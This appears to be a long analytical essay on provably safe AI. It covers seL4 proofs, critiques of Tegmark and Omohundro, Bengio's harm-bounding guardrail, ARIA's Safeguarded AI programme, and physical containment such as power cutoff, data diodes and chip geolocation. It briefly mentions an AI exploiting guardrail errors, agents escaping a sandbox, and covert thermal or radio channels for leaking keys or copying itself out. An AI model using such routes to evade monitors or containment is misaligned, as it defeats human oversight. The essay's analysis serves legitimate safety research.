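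seL4 also says that "you have to trust us" on one part of the argument. The kernel controls virtual memory, which keeps programs out of one another's data but also affects how the kernel reads its own memory. The developers proved a set of conditions meant to keep this safe, but the proof checker could not determine whether the set was complete.

Rowhammer, an overheated processor or a cosmic ray that flips a bit would each violate the assumption about hardware. The developers call their list of assumptions exhaustive, but that is partly because this one is so broad. They quote the same remark by Einstein that critics of provably safe AI use, and say that even a mathematical proof gives "no absolute guarantees about the physical world".

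Still, the proofs show that the kernel's code does what its specification requires, which seL4 notes is enough to exclude whole classes of common errors. Attackers have exploited one of these, the buffer overflow, for decades. It occurs when a program writes past the end of the memory set aside for it.

The list of assumptions has also shrunk. In 2009, Klein and his colleagues had to assume that the compiler, which translates the kernel's source code into machine instructions, made no mistakes. On some processors, automatic tools now prove that the translated code matches the source, so nobody has to trust the compiler.

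Klein's team still tests the kernel. Klein told Paulson that they test the code that the proofs assume to be correct, unverified configurations, speed, and how the kernel works with other software. They also test verified code to check that the specification captures what they intended. Paulson says the evidence suggests that people don't find bugs in verified code. The bugs that researchers found in CompCert, a verified compiler, were in its unverified parts, so an attacker who knew this would look there first.

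### Dickson's Mars lander

In 2024, Andrew Dickson objected to provably safe AI on grounds much like Fetzer's. The first of several limitations he described is that proofs apply to systems of symbols and not to the world. He expects researchers to get, at best, guarantees about rough approximations of an AI system's behavior over short periods.

One of Dickson's examples is NASA's Perseverance rover, which landed on Mars in 2021. Engineers had used a formal tool called PropCheck to search for every possible design error in a computer system that helped it land. As Dickson points out, this could not rule out a short circuit, a defective transistor or a failure in the descent itself. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and according to one analysis he cites, software accounts for roughly 20% of the risk. On those figures, eliminating every software fault would have reduced the failure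 rate only from 50% to 40%.

The example shows that verifying the software is not enough to verify a landing. Nobody at NASA was trying to prove that the rover would land safely, so the example doesn't show how much of a landing engineers could verify.

Dickson also wrote that supporters of guaranteed safe AI mostly hope to prove a failure rate of zero. Martinez Suñe objected that Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the risk be quantified, not that it be zero. The objection is fair to their paper, but proof in Tegmark's strong sense does require that the harm be impossible.

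### Conservative models and bounded errors

Nora Ammann, a co-author of the paper by Dalrymple and colleagues, replied to Dickson and other critics in *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*. She agrees that no model represents the world perfectly, but says a model can support a guarantee without being exact. For example, a model might only give 50 degrees as an upper limit on a temperature. If the temperature does stay below that limit, it doesn't matter that the model can't predict its exact value.

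Specialists call this a sound overapproximation, meaning that the model allows everything the real system can do and probably more. A model needs only this property to be adequate. If it allows behavior that the device can't produce, engineers may reject some safe designs, but they won't approve a dangerous one. For example, a conservative model of the five-pin lock would let each pin move within its hole. Nobody could have proved the lock secure using that model, which is the right result because burglars can pick it.

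Dickson had also argued that nobody could collect accurate enough data about a system's starting conditions. Omohundro replies that a proof does not have to simulate what will happen. His example is a weight on a spring, which obeys the equation m d²x/dt² = −kx, where m is the mass, x the distance from the resting point and k the stiffness of the spring. The total energy is E = ½mv² + ½kx², where v is the speed. It changes at the rate v(m d²x/dt² + kx), which the equation makes zero, so the energy stays constant. Since ½kx² can't exceed E, the weight can never move farther than √(2E/k) from its resting point. If the stiffness is 100 newtons per metre and the energy is at most half a joule, the weight always stays within 10 centimetres of its resting point, and we can prove this without knowing where it started.

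Proofs can bound errors in a calculation in a similar way. The computer keeps an interval that is certain to contain the true value, instead of a single number, and the engineer proves that the interval never overlaps the unsafe region. The intervals can become too wide to be useful. Omohundro gives the example of x − x, where x is somewhere between 0 and 1. A simple program treats the two x's as unrelated and gives a range of −1 to 1, although the answer is always 0. Dividing the range of x into ten parts narrows the result to between −0.1 and 0.1, but takes ten times as much work.

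But the bound on the weight holds only if nobody pushes it, and an attacker might. Omohundro accepts that the accuracy a model needs depends on the adversary. He thinks a weak model is often enough against a typical person, but a powerful AI will look for whatever the model leaves out. For instance, excellent equations for steel beams won't help an engineer if an attacker has tampered with the steel at the mill. He wants models to include these vulnerabilities.

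He is confident that the lowest model in the stack, known physics, is reliable. He cites the physicist Sean Carroll's argument that known physics accurately predicts everything in ordinary life, at energies up to about 10^11 electronvolts and away from extreme gravity. Chemical bonds are well within that limit, at fewer than ten electronvolts. This is a good reply to the objection that physics is too incomplete for proofs about machines. But Rowhammer, lock-picking and the bright-light attack on quantum key distribution all involve physics that people understood long before the attacks. The designers' models failed because they left out something about a particular machine.

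For this kind of failure, Ammann also suggests a monitor that compares the running system with the model's predictions and, if they diverge, hands control to a simpler, more cautious backup. In one version, engineers only have to prove that the backup could still recover the system after the next couple of steps, not that the advanced AI controller will keep it safe indefinitely. If those steps would take the system beyond recovery, the backup takes over.

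Zac Hatfield-Dodds, another critic, approved of monitoring but wrote that it "would be entirely pointless if you believed that we had a guarantee". He is right if the guarantee is meant to be unconditional. But if it depends on the model being adequate, a monitor is a sensible way to keep testing whether it is after deployment. Monitoring works best against drift and accidents. An attacker could do the damage before the monitor reacted, or keep its readings normal, as the eavesdropper did with the quantum key.

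Ammann's claims are also narrower than Tegmark's. She recommends the approach for well-understood fields, such as electrical grids, and does not expect it to work on an AI that can discover and exploit new physical principles. Tegmark wants a guarantee that holds against any attacker that obeys the laws of physics, including undiscovered ones.

### Putting a number on the remaining doubt

Bev Littlewood, who doubted that testing could justify high reliability, and John Rushby, one of the inventors of Assurance 2.0, expressed the value of a proof in terms of how likely it is that the program is perfect. Rushby's *On the reliability of Monitored Systems* defines perfect software as software that will never fail in operation, however long anyone uses it. He judges failure against the critical claims in the safety case rather than the written specification, which may be wrong. A reviewer who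 isn't certain that a program is perfect can still think it probably is, and can become more confident as engineers analyse it further.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012) applied this in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* to a system with two safeguards, either of which can bring it to a safe state. Safeguard A is complicated and fails occasionally. Safeguard B is so simple, and engineers have analysed it so thoroughly, that it may be perfect. Suppose A fails on one demand in 10,000 and B has a one in 1,000 chance of being imperfect. The system can fail only if A fails and B is imperfect, so the probability of failure on a given demand is at most 1/10,000 × 1/1,000, or one in ten million.

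Multiplying the failure rates of two ordinary safeguards would be a mistake, because the safeguards may fail on the same inputs, as Knight and Leveson's programs did. Multiplying is legitimate here because B is either perfect or imperfect before anyone uses it, and that doesn't change from one demand to the next. A reviewer's beliefs about the two safeguards may still be linked, since someone who overrates A's designers may overrate B's too. *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, by Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues, also addresses this difficulty.

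If an attacker can defeat A at will, the risk rises to the 1 in 1,000 chance that B is imperfect.

We can apply the same reasoning to the three premises. The device is safe if all of them are true, so the probability that it is unsafe is at most the sum of the probabilities that each one is false. This holds even if the doubts are linked. Suppose the chance of a mistake in the proof is one in a million, the chance that the model is inadequate is 7 in 10,000, and the chance that the specification is inadequate is 3 in 10,000. The doubts about the model and the specification add up to one in 1,000. The argument then supports a probability of safety of just under 999 in 1,000. A flawless proof checker would raise this to exactly 999 in 1,000, and no improvement in the mathematics could raise it further. (The device might be safe even if a premise is false, but the proof would no longer be a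 reason to think so.)

That is far too little confidence for the most dangerous systems. The earlier example of releasing a very dangerous model allowed a doubt of only about one in a million, and this argument leaves a doubt of about one in a thousand.

Even so, the proof gives a 99.9% chance that no attack will ever work, no matter how many times an attacker tries. That is much stronger protection than a filter that stops 999 of every 1,000 attacks, which a persistent attacker will get past.

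The figures in the example are invented, and real ones are hard to get. *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system* proposes using the operating records of similar earlier systems. If we treat each earlier system as one trial, the rule from the section on testing suggests that we would need about 3,000 of them, without a single imperfect one, to claim with 95% confidence that no more than one system in 1,000 is imperfect. Some of those earlier systems might have undiscovered flaws that a superintelligent attacker might find.

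### Does every strong proof contain a weak one?

A proof about a real machine depends on someone deciding from evidence that the model and the specification are adequate, and that person can be mistaken, biased or manipulated like any other judge.

The proof still makes the judge's job easier. A reviewer of seL4 can concentrate on a few hundred lines of assembly, the boot code, the hardware and the specification, instead of having to consider how thousands of lines of code behave on every possible input. Kang and Kim add that many proofs can share the same checker, axioms and definitions, so experts can spend years examining those shared parts. Only the link between the model and the machine has to be tested separately for each system.

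If many systems share a false premise, all of them are vulnerable at once. Rowhammer threatened computers from many manufacturers because they used similar memory chips. Attackers also have an advantage when a proof relies on a model being adequate, because they need to find only one thing the device can do that the model doesn't include.

The judge also needs a different kind of evidence. A judge who relies on an AI system's good behaviour has to decide whether it would behave equally well when nobody was testing it. Trusting the proof about its container depends instead on whether memory cells hold their charge and whether a cable leads where the plans show, and an engineer can examine a cable without asking the AI anything.

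## The argument that only strong proof is enough

*Provably Safe Systems* has the subtitle "The Only Path to Controllable AGI". Tegmark and Omohundro defend the word "only" near the end of the paper, in an argument with roughly these steps:

1. If a statement is true in all models of a set of axioms, it has a proof from those axioms.
2. Every computer has a finite number of states.
3. So if a safety property of a computer has no proof, there is a way to violate it.
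4. A sufficiently capable AI may well find that way, and a malicious one will use it.
5. People without a proof have to rely on beliefs and evidence, which an adversary can manipulate. Nobody can manipulate a proof.
6. So people need technology that has a proof of safety.

### Does a missing proof mean there is a flaw?

The first step is Gödel's completeness theorem, which he proved two years before the incompleteness theorem that limits proofs about proof checkers. To a logician, a model is any structure in which all the axioms are true, unlike an engineer's model, which describes one particular machine.

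Suppose the only axiom about a lock is that the bolt draws back whenever somebody turns the correct key. The statement "the bolt never draws back at any other time" can't be proved, because a lock that also opened by itself at midnight would satisfy the axiom. By the completeness theorem, whenever a statement can't be proved from a set of axioms, some structure satisfies the axioms but violates the statement. But the actual lock may never open without the key, in which case the axioms were merely incomplete.

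With programs, the structure can be much stranger. Take the program that wipes the disk if it finds a Collatz sequence that returns to its starting number without passing through 1. Suppose no such sequence exists, but the usual axioms of arithmetic can't prove it. The completeness theorem then guarantees a structure that satisfies the axioms and in which the program does wipe the disk. That structure contains extra "numbers" larger than every ordinary number, and the program wipes the disk only after running for one of these extra numbers of steps, which no real computer can do.

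The second step repairs the argument. For example, a junction with two traffic lights, each of which can be red, amber or green, has nine possible states. Both lights start red. Either can then turn green, then amber, then red again, while the other stays red. Following every possible change from the start leads to only five states, and in each of them at least one light is red. This list proves that the lights never let both streams of traffic through at once. If one of the other four states had turned up, the changes leading to it would have shown how a crash could happen.

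The same method works in principle for any finite machine, provided that the axioms say what it does in every state. Either the list of reachable states includes a bad one or the list is itself a proof. Tegmark and Omohundro are therefore right about the third step for a fully described computer, and they don't need Gödel's theorem to establish it. (Whether the description fits the real computer is the separate question of model adequacy.)

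The list of states quickly becomes too long to check. A memory of 300 bits has more possible states than the observable universe has atoms. If each of those atoms, about 10^80 of them, had been a computer checking a trillion states a second since the Big Bang, together they would have finished checking a 300-bit machine. But they would have checked less than one fifty-billionth of the states of a machine with 400 bits, which is enough memory for about 50 letters of text.

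Engineers avoid such lists by finding an invariant, as with the counter that stays even, but a safe machine may have no short invariant. Most complexity theorists believe that no method of proof can give short proofs for all safe machines of this kind, although nobody has proved this. "Short" means that the length grows no faster than some fixed power of the size of the machine's description. If a team looks for a proof and fails, the machine may therefore be flawed, it may be safe and have a proof that the team missed, or it may be safe but have no proof short enough to write down.

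A reviewer on the blog Bayesian Investor accepts the third step only if people ask for exactly the safety properties they need and have unlimited computing power to search for proofs. The reviewer expects people to get the properties wrong. If they ask for more than they need, failing to find a proof doesn't indicate danger, and if they ask for too little, they may be harmed even with a proof.

The best reply Tegmark and Omohundro could make is that they don't have to judge machines that already exist. They point out that it is often better to create code and proof together, so engineers could build only machines whose proofs they already have. This is a good policy, but it rests on a weaker claim than the third step. It avoids systems without a known proof because nobody can be sure they are safe, even though they may be perfectly safe.

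### Will an AI find the flaw?

Encryption relies on the fact that a way in can exist without a capable attacker being able to find it. If a company encrypts a file with a random 256-bit key, an attacker would have to search for that key, and even counting through the possible keys would take more energy than the Sun will ever produce.

Although the key is supposed to open the file, the company requires that only people who were given the key get in. A stranger could violate this requirement by guessing the key, but the company tolerates that risk because a correct guess is so unlikely.

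Tegmark and Omohundro themselves recommend cryptography as a pattern for proofs about hardware. Cryptographers typically prove that an attacker with a stated amount of computing power has at most a tiny probability of success, usually on the assumption that some mathematical problem is hard. If the attacker makes 10^18 guesses at a random 128-bit key, the probability that one is right is 10^18/2^128, or about 3 in 10^21. Such a proof bounds the chance of finding a successful attack but doesn't show that none exists.

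Most flaws, however, are easier to find than a random key, because a programming mistake leaves clues in the code that an attacker can reason from. Events in 2026 made the fourth step more plausible for ordinary software than it was when Tegmark and Omohundro wrote. People using AI found errors in the kernels of Lean and Rocq that had survived many releases, and OpenAI's agents escaped from a sandbox by combining vulnerabilities that its tests had missed.

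Tegmark and Omohundro also expect no shortage of malicious users. They recall that after Meta gave academic researchers access to a language model, somebody leaked it within a week. Somebody else turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT" and gave it the goal of destroying humanity. Chaos-GPT lacked the ability to do so, but Tegmark and Omohundro see no ordinary political or corporate process that could keep a more capable model from such people.

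The fourth step is therefore a reasonable warning about complicated software that faces a determined attacker, but it does not always hold. An attacker's chance of finding a flaw depends on how well the flaw is hidden and how much computing power the attacker has, and a designer can sometimes control both.

### Can an adversary manipulate all the evidence?

Tegmark and Omohundro say that in an adversarial setting it is "very easy" to manipulate beliefs and manufacture evidence. They conclude that only mathematical proof provides information people can trust absolutely. In an online discussion of their paper, Omohundro also included physical law, calling mathematical proof and physical law the only absolute guarantees we have.

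If an adversary could fake any evidence, the proposal to rely on strong proof would fail too. Such a proof depends on the laws of physics, which people know from experiments, and on the chip in the data centre matching the chip in the proof, which people know from inspection. The adversary could fake the results of both, so a strong proof would be no more trustworthy than a test record.

The argument can be saved by distinguishing evidence that the adversary can influence from evidence that it can't. An AI can influence the results of a safety test by choosing how to behave, but it could not have influenced the tests of the conservation of energy that physicists ran for more than a century before anyone built a language model.

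This is a persuasive case for preferring some kinds of evidence, but it no longer separates proof from other hard-to-fake evidence. If several engineers measure the thickness of a steel wall with their own instruments, their results would also be hard for a computer program to fake. And a valid proof can mislead people if someone has secretly replaced the chip it describes.

### What "only" means

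Tegmark and Omohundro claim that their approach may be the only *guaranteed* way to control a superintelligence. They also make a separate claim, easily confused with the first, that their approach is likely the only way to avoid existential risk, meaning human extinction or a comparable catastrophe.

The first claim is close to true by definition, since a safeguard with no guarantee can't guarantee anything. The second is much stronger, and the argument doesn't establish it. The paper itself distinguishes a world that turns out to be safe from one in which people have extremely high confidence that it is. Someone who gets home without an accident in a car with worn brakes was lucky, but still got home safely. To show that proof is the only way to avoid disaster, Tegmark and Omohundro would have to show that every unproved safeguard will fail. The fourth step shows at most that many probably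 will.

They answer that supporters of other approaches "owe a detailed explanation of how they guarantee success". But their own approach lacks such an explanation in at least two places, the first of which is training. The Bayesian Investor reviewer notices that the plan uses neural networks to discover algorithms, so somebody has to run a powerful, unproven network before any verified code exists. This seems to conflict with the rule that powerful hardware should run only code that carries a proof. The reviewer thinks one might have to prove that nothing can leave the training run except through the verification process.

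The second is that the whole world has to take part. Tegmark and Omohundro want global standards that prevent all sufficiently powerful hardware from running unproven code. The reviewer gives the strategy about a 50% chance of significantly reducing the risk from AI if the world coordinated to require it, but finds it hard to see how the world would do so.

### The case against asking for proof

Yudkowsky and Soares are more pessimistic about superintelligence than Tegmark and Omohundro, but they ask for less assurance that it is safe. On the companion site to their book, If Anyone Builds It, they say that a proof of safety would probably not be worth producing even if somebody could do it, and that they approve of society taking justified risks. They object because they think the danger is enormous, not because a little doubt remains. They compare the situation to a car speeding towards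 a cliff, where the passengers should shout "stop" instead of complaining about the seatbelts.

On this view, the weakest standard of proof used in court, the balance of probabilities, would be enough to forbid building superintelligence with present methods, because a claim that it is safe would fail even that test. Nobody therefore needs to argue about whether the threshold should be 0.999999. Asking for a proof might even mislead people into thinking that developers have nearly finished the job and need only remove the last uncertainty.

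Tegmark and Omohundro could reply that they are answering a different question from Yudkowsky and Soares, who explain why people should stop now. Tegmark and Omohundro want to know what would make it acceptable to continue. A society that takes justified risks needs a way to recognize which risks are justified, and the site's page on proof doesn't give a threshold. On cost, Tegmark and Omohundro point out that the world economy produced about $105 trillion in 2023, and ask whether human survival is worth $1 trillion, or $50 trillion.

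The two positions are compatible. Someone could think that present methods are nowhere near safe enough, that a strong proof of general safety is unattainable, and that strong proofs of a few narrow properties would still be useful. It is harder to decide what to require of a system that might be safe but has no proof.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and its levels

Dalrymple and colleagues, who include Tegmark and Omohundro, try to answer this by placing methods on a scale. Their quantitative guarantees have three parts. A world model describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier checks the AI against both.

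One of their examples is a machine that makes DNA to order. The specification requires it to refuse sequences that people could use to make a pathogen or a poison. The world model relates molecular structure to disease. For each order, an AI would check whether the risk is below a conservative limit. Physics alone couldn't supply the world model, because whether a molecule is poisonous also depends on facts about human cells, which biologists would have to learn from experiments.

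The paper ranks the possible versions of each part by how much safety each one would give if it worked. The table shows some of the levels.

| | World model | Safety specification | Verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 0: none, with assumptions hidden in the training data | 0: none | 0: no quantitative guarantee |
| Low | 1: a trained simulator that nobody can inspect | 2: ordinary language, interpreted by an AI that nobody can inspect | 2: a standard set of tests |
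| Middle | 3: models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited | 4: formal logic, with neural networks to recognize some human concepts | 6: a search that would cover every input if it ran for ever |
| High | 4: models proved to be sound simplifications of physical law | 6: comprehensive hand-written rules | 9: a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, which may be zero |
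| Highest | 5: none, because the specification has to hold in every possible world | 7: everything people might want, in every context | 10: the same as 9, with a proof short enough for people to read |

The company's 200 test attacks on its monitoring would rank near the bottom of the verifier scale. Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees begin at level 8, where a time-limited search comes with a calculation of how much it has not covered. Proof in Tegmark's strong sense would need a world model at level 4 or 5 and a verifier at level 9 or 10 that puts the probability of failure at zero.

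Engineers can mix levels within one system, for example by using physics for its sensors and a weaker level for the people around it. Predicting what people will do is very hard, so the paper suggests listing everything a person might do and proving that the system is safe in each case. Similarly, a conservative model of the lock lets the pins move about in their holes.

Critics say the world is too complicated for proofs of safety. Dalrymple and colleagues reply that every safety method depends on beliefs about the world, and that a world model at least makes these beliefs explicit, so that others can challenge them. They also say the guarantee should weaken as the model becomes less reliable. Suppose the world model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step. If the verifier proves the system safe for n steps in the model, the real system is safe for all n steps with probability at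 least (1 − ε)^n.

With an error rate of one in a million and one step a second, the formula's guarantee falls from 99.9% after a quarter of an hour to about 35% after 12 days and practically nothing after a year. The real system might do better, since the formula treats every error in the model as a disaster, but nobody could promise that it would. One remedy in the paper is to approve a system for a limited time, then shut it down or switch it to a safe mode unless somebody verifies it again.

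Tegmark and Omohundro's co-authored paper also says that guaranteed safe AI "may not be the only route" to quantitative guarantees. This concedes little, because the alternative it describes is what Tegmark and Omohundro had originally proposed: extracting an understandable algorithm from a neural network and proving things about the algorithm directly. The paper still argues that tests alone are not enough for safety-critical AI, but it recommends pursuing several lines of research at once, including testing.

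### Bengio's cautious committee

A verifier needs a way to calculate a bound when nobody knows which world model is true. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks who helped write *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, has proposed one. An AI would estimate the risk of each action before another AI takes it, and would block the action if the risk is too high.

Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, explain the idea with a committee. Each member has a theory of the world that fits the available data, and one of them is right, but nobody knows which. A majority vote isn't safe, because the member who is right may be outvoted. If the committee always believed the member who predicts the most harm, it would never underestimate the risk, but it might forbid nearly everything. The compromise is to also consider how plausible each theory is.

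Suppose three theories have probabilities of 60%, 30% and 10%, given the data. Under these theories, the chance that an action does harm is 1%, 20% and 50%, respectively. The method multiplies the two figures for each theory, which gives 0.006, 0.06 and 0.05. It then selects the theory with the largest product, here the second, and uses its 20% chance of harm as the bound.

If the first theory is true, the real risk is 1% and the bound holds. The bound holds whenever the true theory is the most probable one. Let P be the probability of the true theory given the data, and h the risk according to it. Let Q and k be the same quantities for the theory that the method picks. Because the method picks the theory with the largest product of probability and risk, Ph is at most Qk. If the true theory is the most probable one, Q is at most P, so Ph is at most Pk, and h is at most k. But if the third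 theory is true, the real risk is 50% and the bound of 20% is wrong.

The guarantee therefore depends on having enough data for the true theory to become the most probable. Bengio and colleagues prove that this will eventually happen if the observations are independent and come from an unchanging source, but their theorem gives no bound on how many observations it takes. They also prove bounds for the more realistic case in which observations depend on one another, but these hold only with some probability. In every case, the true theory must be among the candidates from the start, with a probability above zero. In 1862, for example, no physicist's theory of the Sun included nuclear fusion, so combining physicists' theories could not have produced the right one.

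Bengio, in *Bounding the probability of harm from an AI to create a guardrail*, lists further problems. Exact calculation of these probabilities is possible only in small examples, so a neural network would have to estimate them. The estimates would contain errors, which the AI that proposes actions might learn to exploit. But he expects more computing power to improve the estimates, which could make this kind of AI safer.

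A guardrail like this is also bound to make some mistakes. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) uses undecidability results, which limit every program that judges other programs, to show that no algorithm can block all dangerous programs without also blocking some safe ones. Bengio's method is meant to err on the side of blocking too much.

Later work on Scientist AI, Bengio's design for an AI that makes predictions but has no goals of its own, moves the guarantee back to the predictor's training. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) puts an upper limit on the probability that training produces a predictor whose use, even with a guardrail, raises the odds of a harmful event by more than a set amount. The guardrail compares giving an answer with withholding it, so cases where withholding is dangerous need a separate analysis. *AI Safety*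 (2026) treats the predictor as one part of a larger system, alongside independent verification and other controls.

None of this shows that harm is impossible. A discussion post with the same title as the committee paper, *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, describes the goal as "a safety case involving proofs" and contrasts this with a formal proof of safety. That seems right, because the theorems would be steps in an argument, and somebody would still have to judge whether the list of theories was long enough.

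### What happened to the British programme

The largest public test of these ideas is Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). Dalrymple launched it in 2024 to show that AI could do valuable work in systems such as power grids under mathematical guarantees. He also hoped to build agreement that people should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a system that verifies what the AI proposes before it takes effect.

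ARIA has since dropped much of this plan. It cancelled the part of the programme that would have trained specialized AI because, according to a November 2025 interview (ARIA, 2025), general-purpose models were improving so fast that they would probably soon have most of the necessary skills. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for this work to software tools for modelling and verification.

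ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of projects on physical systems and turned the programme to cybersecurity. *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's web page, says that progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available. A gatekeeper can't protect people from an openly available model, because anyone can run the model without it.

Nora Ammann, who had defended guaranteed safe AI against Dickson, succeeded Dalrymple as director. In May 2026 she set out a plan in *Safeguarded AI*, writing that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society harder to attack by helping many AI agents write software and designs that come with proofs. It is due to end in late 2027.

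This is a setback for the claim that proof is the only path, because the path needed wide agreement and the programme's own director doubts that agreement will come in time. It is less of a setback for proof itself. Tegmark and Omohundro also wanted to protect computers and infrastructure from hostile AI, and verified software can do some of that even if nobody else adopts it. Ammann cites an American military research programme in which verified components, including seL4, withstood sustained attack by security testers on real systems, among them a helicopter with people on board. (This is test evidence, so it supports the value of proofs in the weak sense.)

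Ammann also points out that a proof is of little use unless other people will rely on it. A regulator who receives a proof from a manufacturer needs good reason to think that it concerns the system in question. ARIA is funding research on this, and on how the people affected by a system could help decide how much risk is acceptable.

### Drugs, percentages and attackers

Tegmark had already left room for something short of impossibility in the talk where he rejected weak proof. He asked at least for quantitative bounds, like those on the side effects of drugs. A drug company gets approval by convincing government-appointed experts. Tegmark and Omohundro would automate the enforcement for AI, but they expect society to agree on the standards.

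Whether a quantitative bound means settling for weak proof depends on where the number comes from. If 3,000 people take a drug in trials and none has a certain side effect, the company can say with 95% confidence that the effect occurs in at most one person in 1,000. This figure is an average over patients like those in the trial, and it is useful because patients are not trying to have side effects. An equivalent figure for an AI, such as one harmful answer per 1,000 ordinary questions, would be nearly worthless against someone searching for a question that always produces a harmful answer.

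The guarantee on a random key is also a probability, but it holds for every method of guessing. Any particular guess has the same 1 in 2^128 chance of being right, because the owner chose the key at random and the attacker had no influence on the choice. Tegmark and Omohundro seem to want bounds of this kind. The research problems in their paper include developing proofs that the probability of an undesirable outcome is below a specified limit.

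A bound that covers every strategy an attacker could use is therefore different from what drug regulators require, and much harder to meet. It is also a better target than the argument that only strong proof is enough suggests. Under that argument, any possible violation is a potential disaster, but a violation that depends on luck the attacker can't improve may be no worse than a meteorite strike. Tegmark's example of side effects literally describes an average over ordinary use, and settling for that would mean going back to weak proof.

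With either kind of bound, somebody still has to decide how much risk to accept, a decision that a proof of impossibility would make unnecessary. Dalrymple and colleagues mention that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within ten years, whereas the failure rate is now below 0.4% per decade. People cross modern bridges without asking for a proof that they can't collapse, but few would accept a 0.4% chance per decade that an AI kills everyone.

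## Hardware and containment properties tested against the strong standard

The laws of physics cover things like energy, light and heat, but not harm. The properties of an AI system that are most likely to meet Tegmark's strong standard therefore concern its hardware and surroundings, such as whether the computer has electricity, what its cables can carry, and where it is.

### Electricity and the ceiling on computation

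A computer with no supply of energy cannot compute. The law behind this is the conservation of energy, and the construction facts are that the machine has no battery, generator or second cable. Most data centres have batteries and generators to keep the computers running during a power cut, so switching off the mains would not stop them. But an inspector can find a diesel generator far more easily than a flaw in a program.

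The claim that a machine is not computing meets the strong standard once somebody has removed all its sources of energy. The claim covers only that machine, so a copy of the AI in another building would keep running. The disconnected machine would also still have its files when the power came back.

It would be more useful to let an AI compute a limited amount. Landauer's limit, the minimum energy needed to erase a bit, caps how fast an ordinary computer can run on a given power supply. At 300 kelvin, a one-kilowatt supply allows at most about 3.5 × 10^23 erasures a second.

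NVIDIA's H100, an AI chip from 2022, draws about 700 watts and can do 989 trillion sixteen-bit operations a second, or about 1.4 × 10^15 per kilowatt. Ho, Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*, estimate that a circuit for multiplying two sixteen-bit numbers might need about 4,800 transistors. If each transistor erased one bit per multiplication, Landauer's limit would still allow about 50,000 times as many operations as the H100 gets from the same power. Newer chips are several times more efficient but remain far from this limit.

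A regulator could do very little with such a loose limit. *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, puts the training of Google's Gemini Ultra at roughly 5 × 10^25 operations. H100s running at full speed would use about 10 million kilowatt-hours to perform them. At Landauer's limit, with 4,800 erasures per operation, the same training would take about 190 kilowatt-hours, roughly what an American home uses in a week. To prevent such a training run by physics alone, the regulator would have to keep every suspect's energy use below 190 kilowatt-hours.

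Current chip technology implies a tighter ceiling. Ho and colleagues added up the energy that the best possible chips of the present kind would lose in switching transistors, charging wires and leaking current. They arrived at a limit of 4.7 × 10^15 four-bit operations per joule, about 200 times the efficiency of processors in 2023. *GATE* combines a similar figure with 1% of the energy the Earth emits, and caps the world's computation at 2 × 10^38 operations a year, enough to train Gemini Ultra four trillion times. These are estimates for one technology, and Ho and colleagues aimed only for accuracy within a factor of ten.

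Even Landauer's limit does not apply to reversible computing, which erases no information. *Energy-Efficient Algorithms* (2016) gives the example of an AND gate, which outputs 1 only if both its inputs are 1. An output of 0 could come from any of the other three pairs of inputs, so the gate loses information that a reversible gate would keep. Ho and colleagues leave out reversible chips because the hardware would need substantial redesign. That is reasonable in a forecast, but a guarantee also has to hold against a superintelligent chip designer.

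Cutting the power completely therefore meets the strong standard, but rationing it usefully limits computation only as long as nobody builds much better chips.

### One-way links

An AI in use needs power, so people may instead try to control what leaves the machine. A one-way optical link, or data diode, has a light source at one end of a fibre and a detector at the other. If the detector is on the AI's computer, people can send data in through the fibre, but the AI cannot reply through it. Governments use such links to bring data into secret networks without letting anything out.

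The guarantee depends on the fact that information cannot travel without a physical carrier. If nothing at the AI's end can put light into the fibre, no software there can send a message along it. An inspector can easily check the few relevant facts about the construction, which are that there is one fibre, no light source at the inner end and no detector at the outer end. However, some semiconductor detectors give off a little light as they work, and an LED can serve as a crude detector. A careful designer would therefore add an optical isolator, which blocks nearly all light travelling the wrong way.

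The link is also awkward to use because ordinary internet software waits for the receiver to acknowledge data, and no acknowledgement can come back. The sender has to repeat the data or add error-correcting information, with no confirmation that enough of it arrived.

For the fibre alone, this comes close to the strong standard, but the computer can also send signals in other ways. Mordechai Guri and his colleagues at Ben-Gurion University have shown that malicious software on an isolated computer can signal through its fan noise, status lights or radio emissions. In 2015 they sent up to eight bits an hour by heating and cooling one computer, which changed the readings of temperature sensors in a computer beside it. At that speed, an AI whose files filled a terabyte would need more than 100 million years to copy itself out, but it could reveal a 256-bit key in 32 hours.

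Shielding weakens radio signals and distance weakens heat, so engineers can put limits on these channels too. To guarantee that no data leaves the room, they would need a limit for every possible carrier, including the power cable and any carrier nobody has thought of.

An AI that can only receive data is useless, so somebody has to read its output on a screen or carry it out on a disk. Designers can restrict how much comes out. An AI that may answer only ten yes-or-no questions, at fixed times so that its delays carry no information, can send at most 2^10 (1,024) different messages. This limit follows from counting, so it holds however intelligent the AI is. But one false "yes" about whether a drug is safe could kill people, and a page of text has room for a persuasive argument or malicious code.

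### Location from the speed of light

Governments also want to know where AI chips are. The United States has restricted exports of the most advanced chips to China since 2022, but smugglers took more than 450,000 there in 2024 and 2025, according to one estimate in Tavenner's *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026).

The speed of light gives a way to check a chip's location:

1. A landmark, which is a trusted server in a known place, sends the chip a random number that nobody could have predicted.
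2. The chip computes a reply from that number and a secret key stored inside it.
3. The landmark measures the time t between sending the number and receiving the reply.

No signal travels faster than light, so if the round trip takes time t, the chip is at most ct/2 away, where c is the speed of light. A reply within one millisecond puts it within 150 kilometres. A guarantee has to assume the full speed of light because an attacker might use radio, even though light in ordinary glass fibre is about a third slower and would lower the limit to 100 kilometres.

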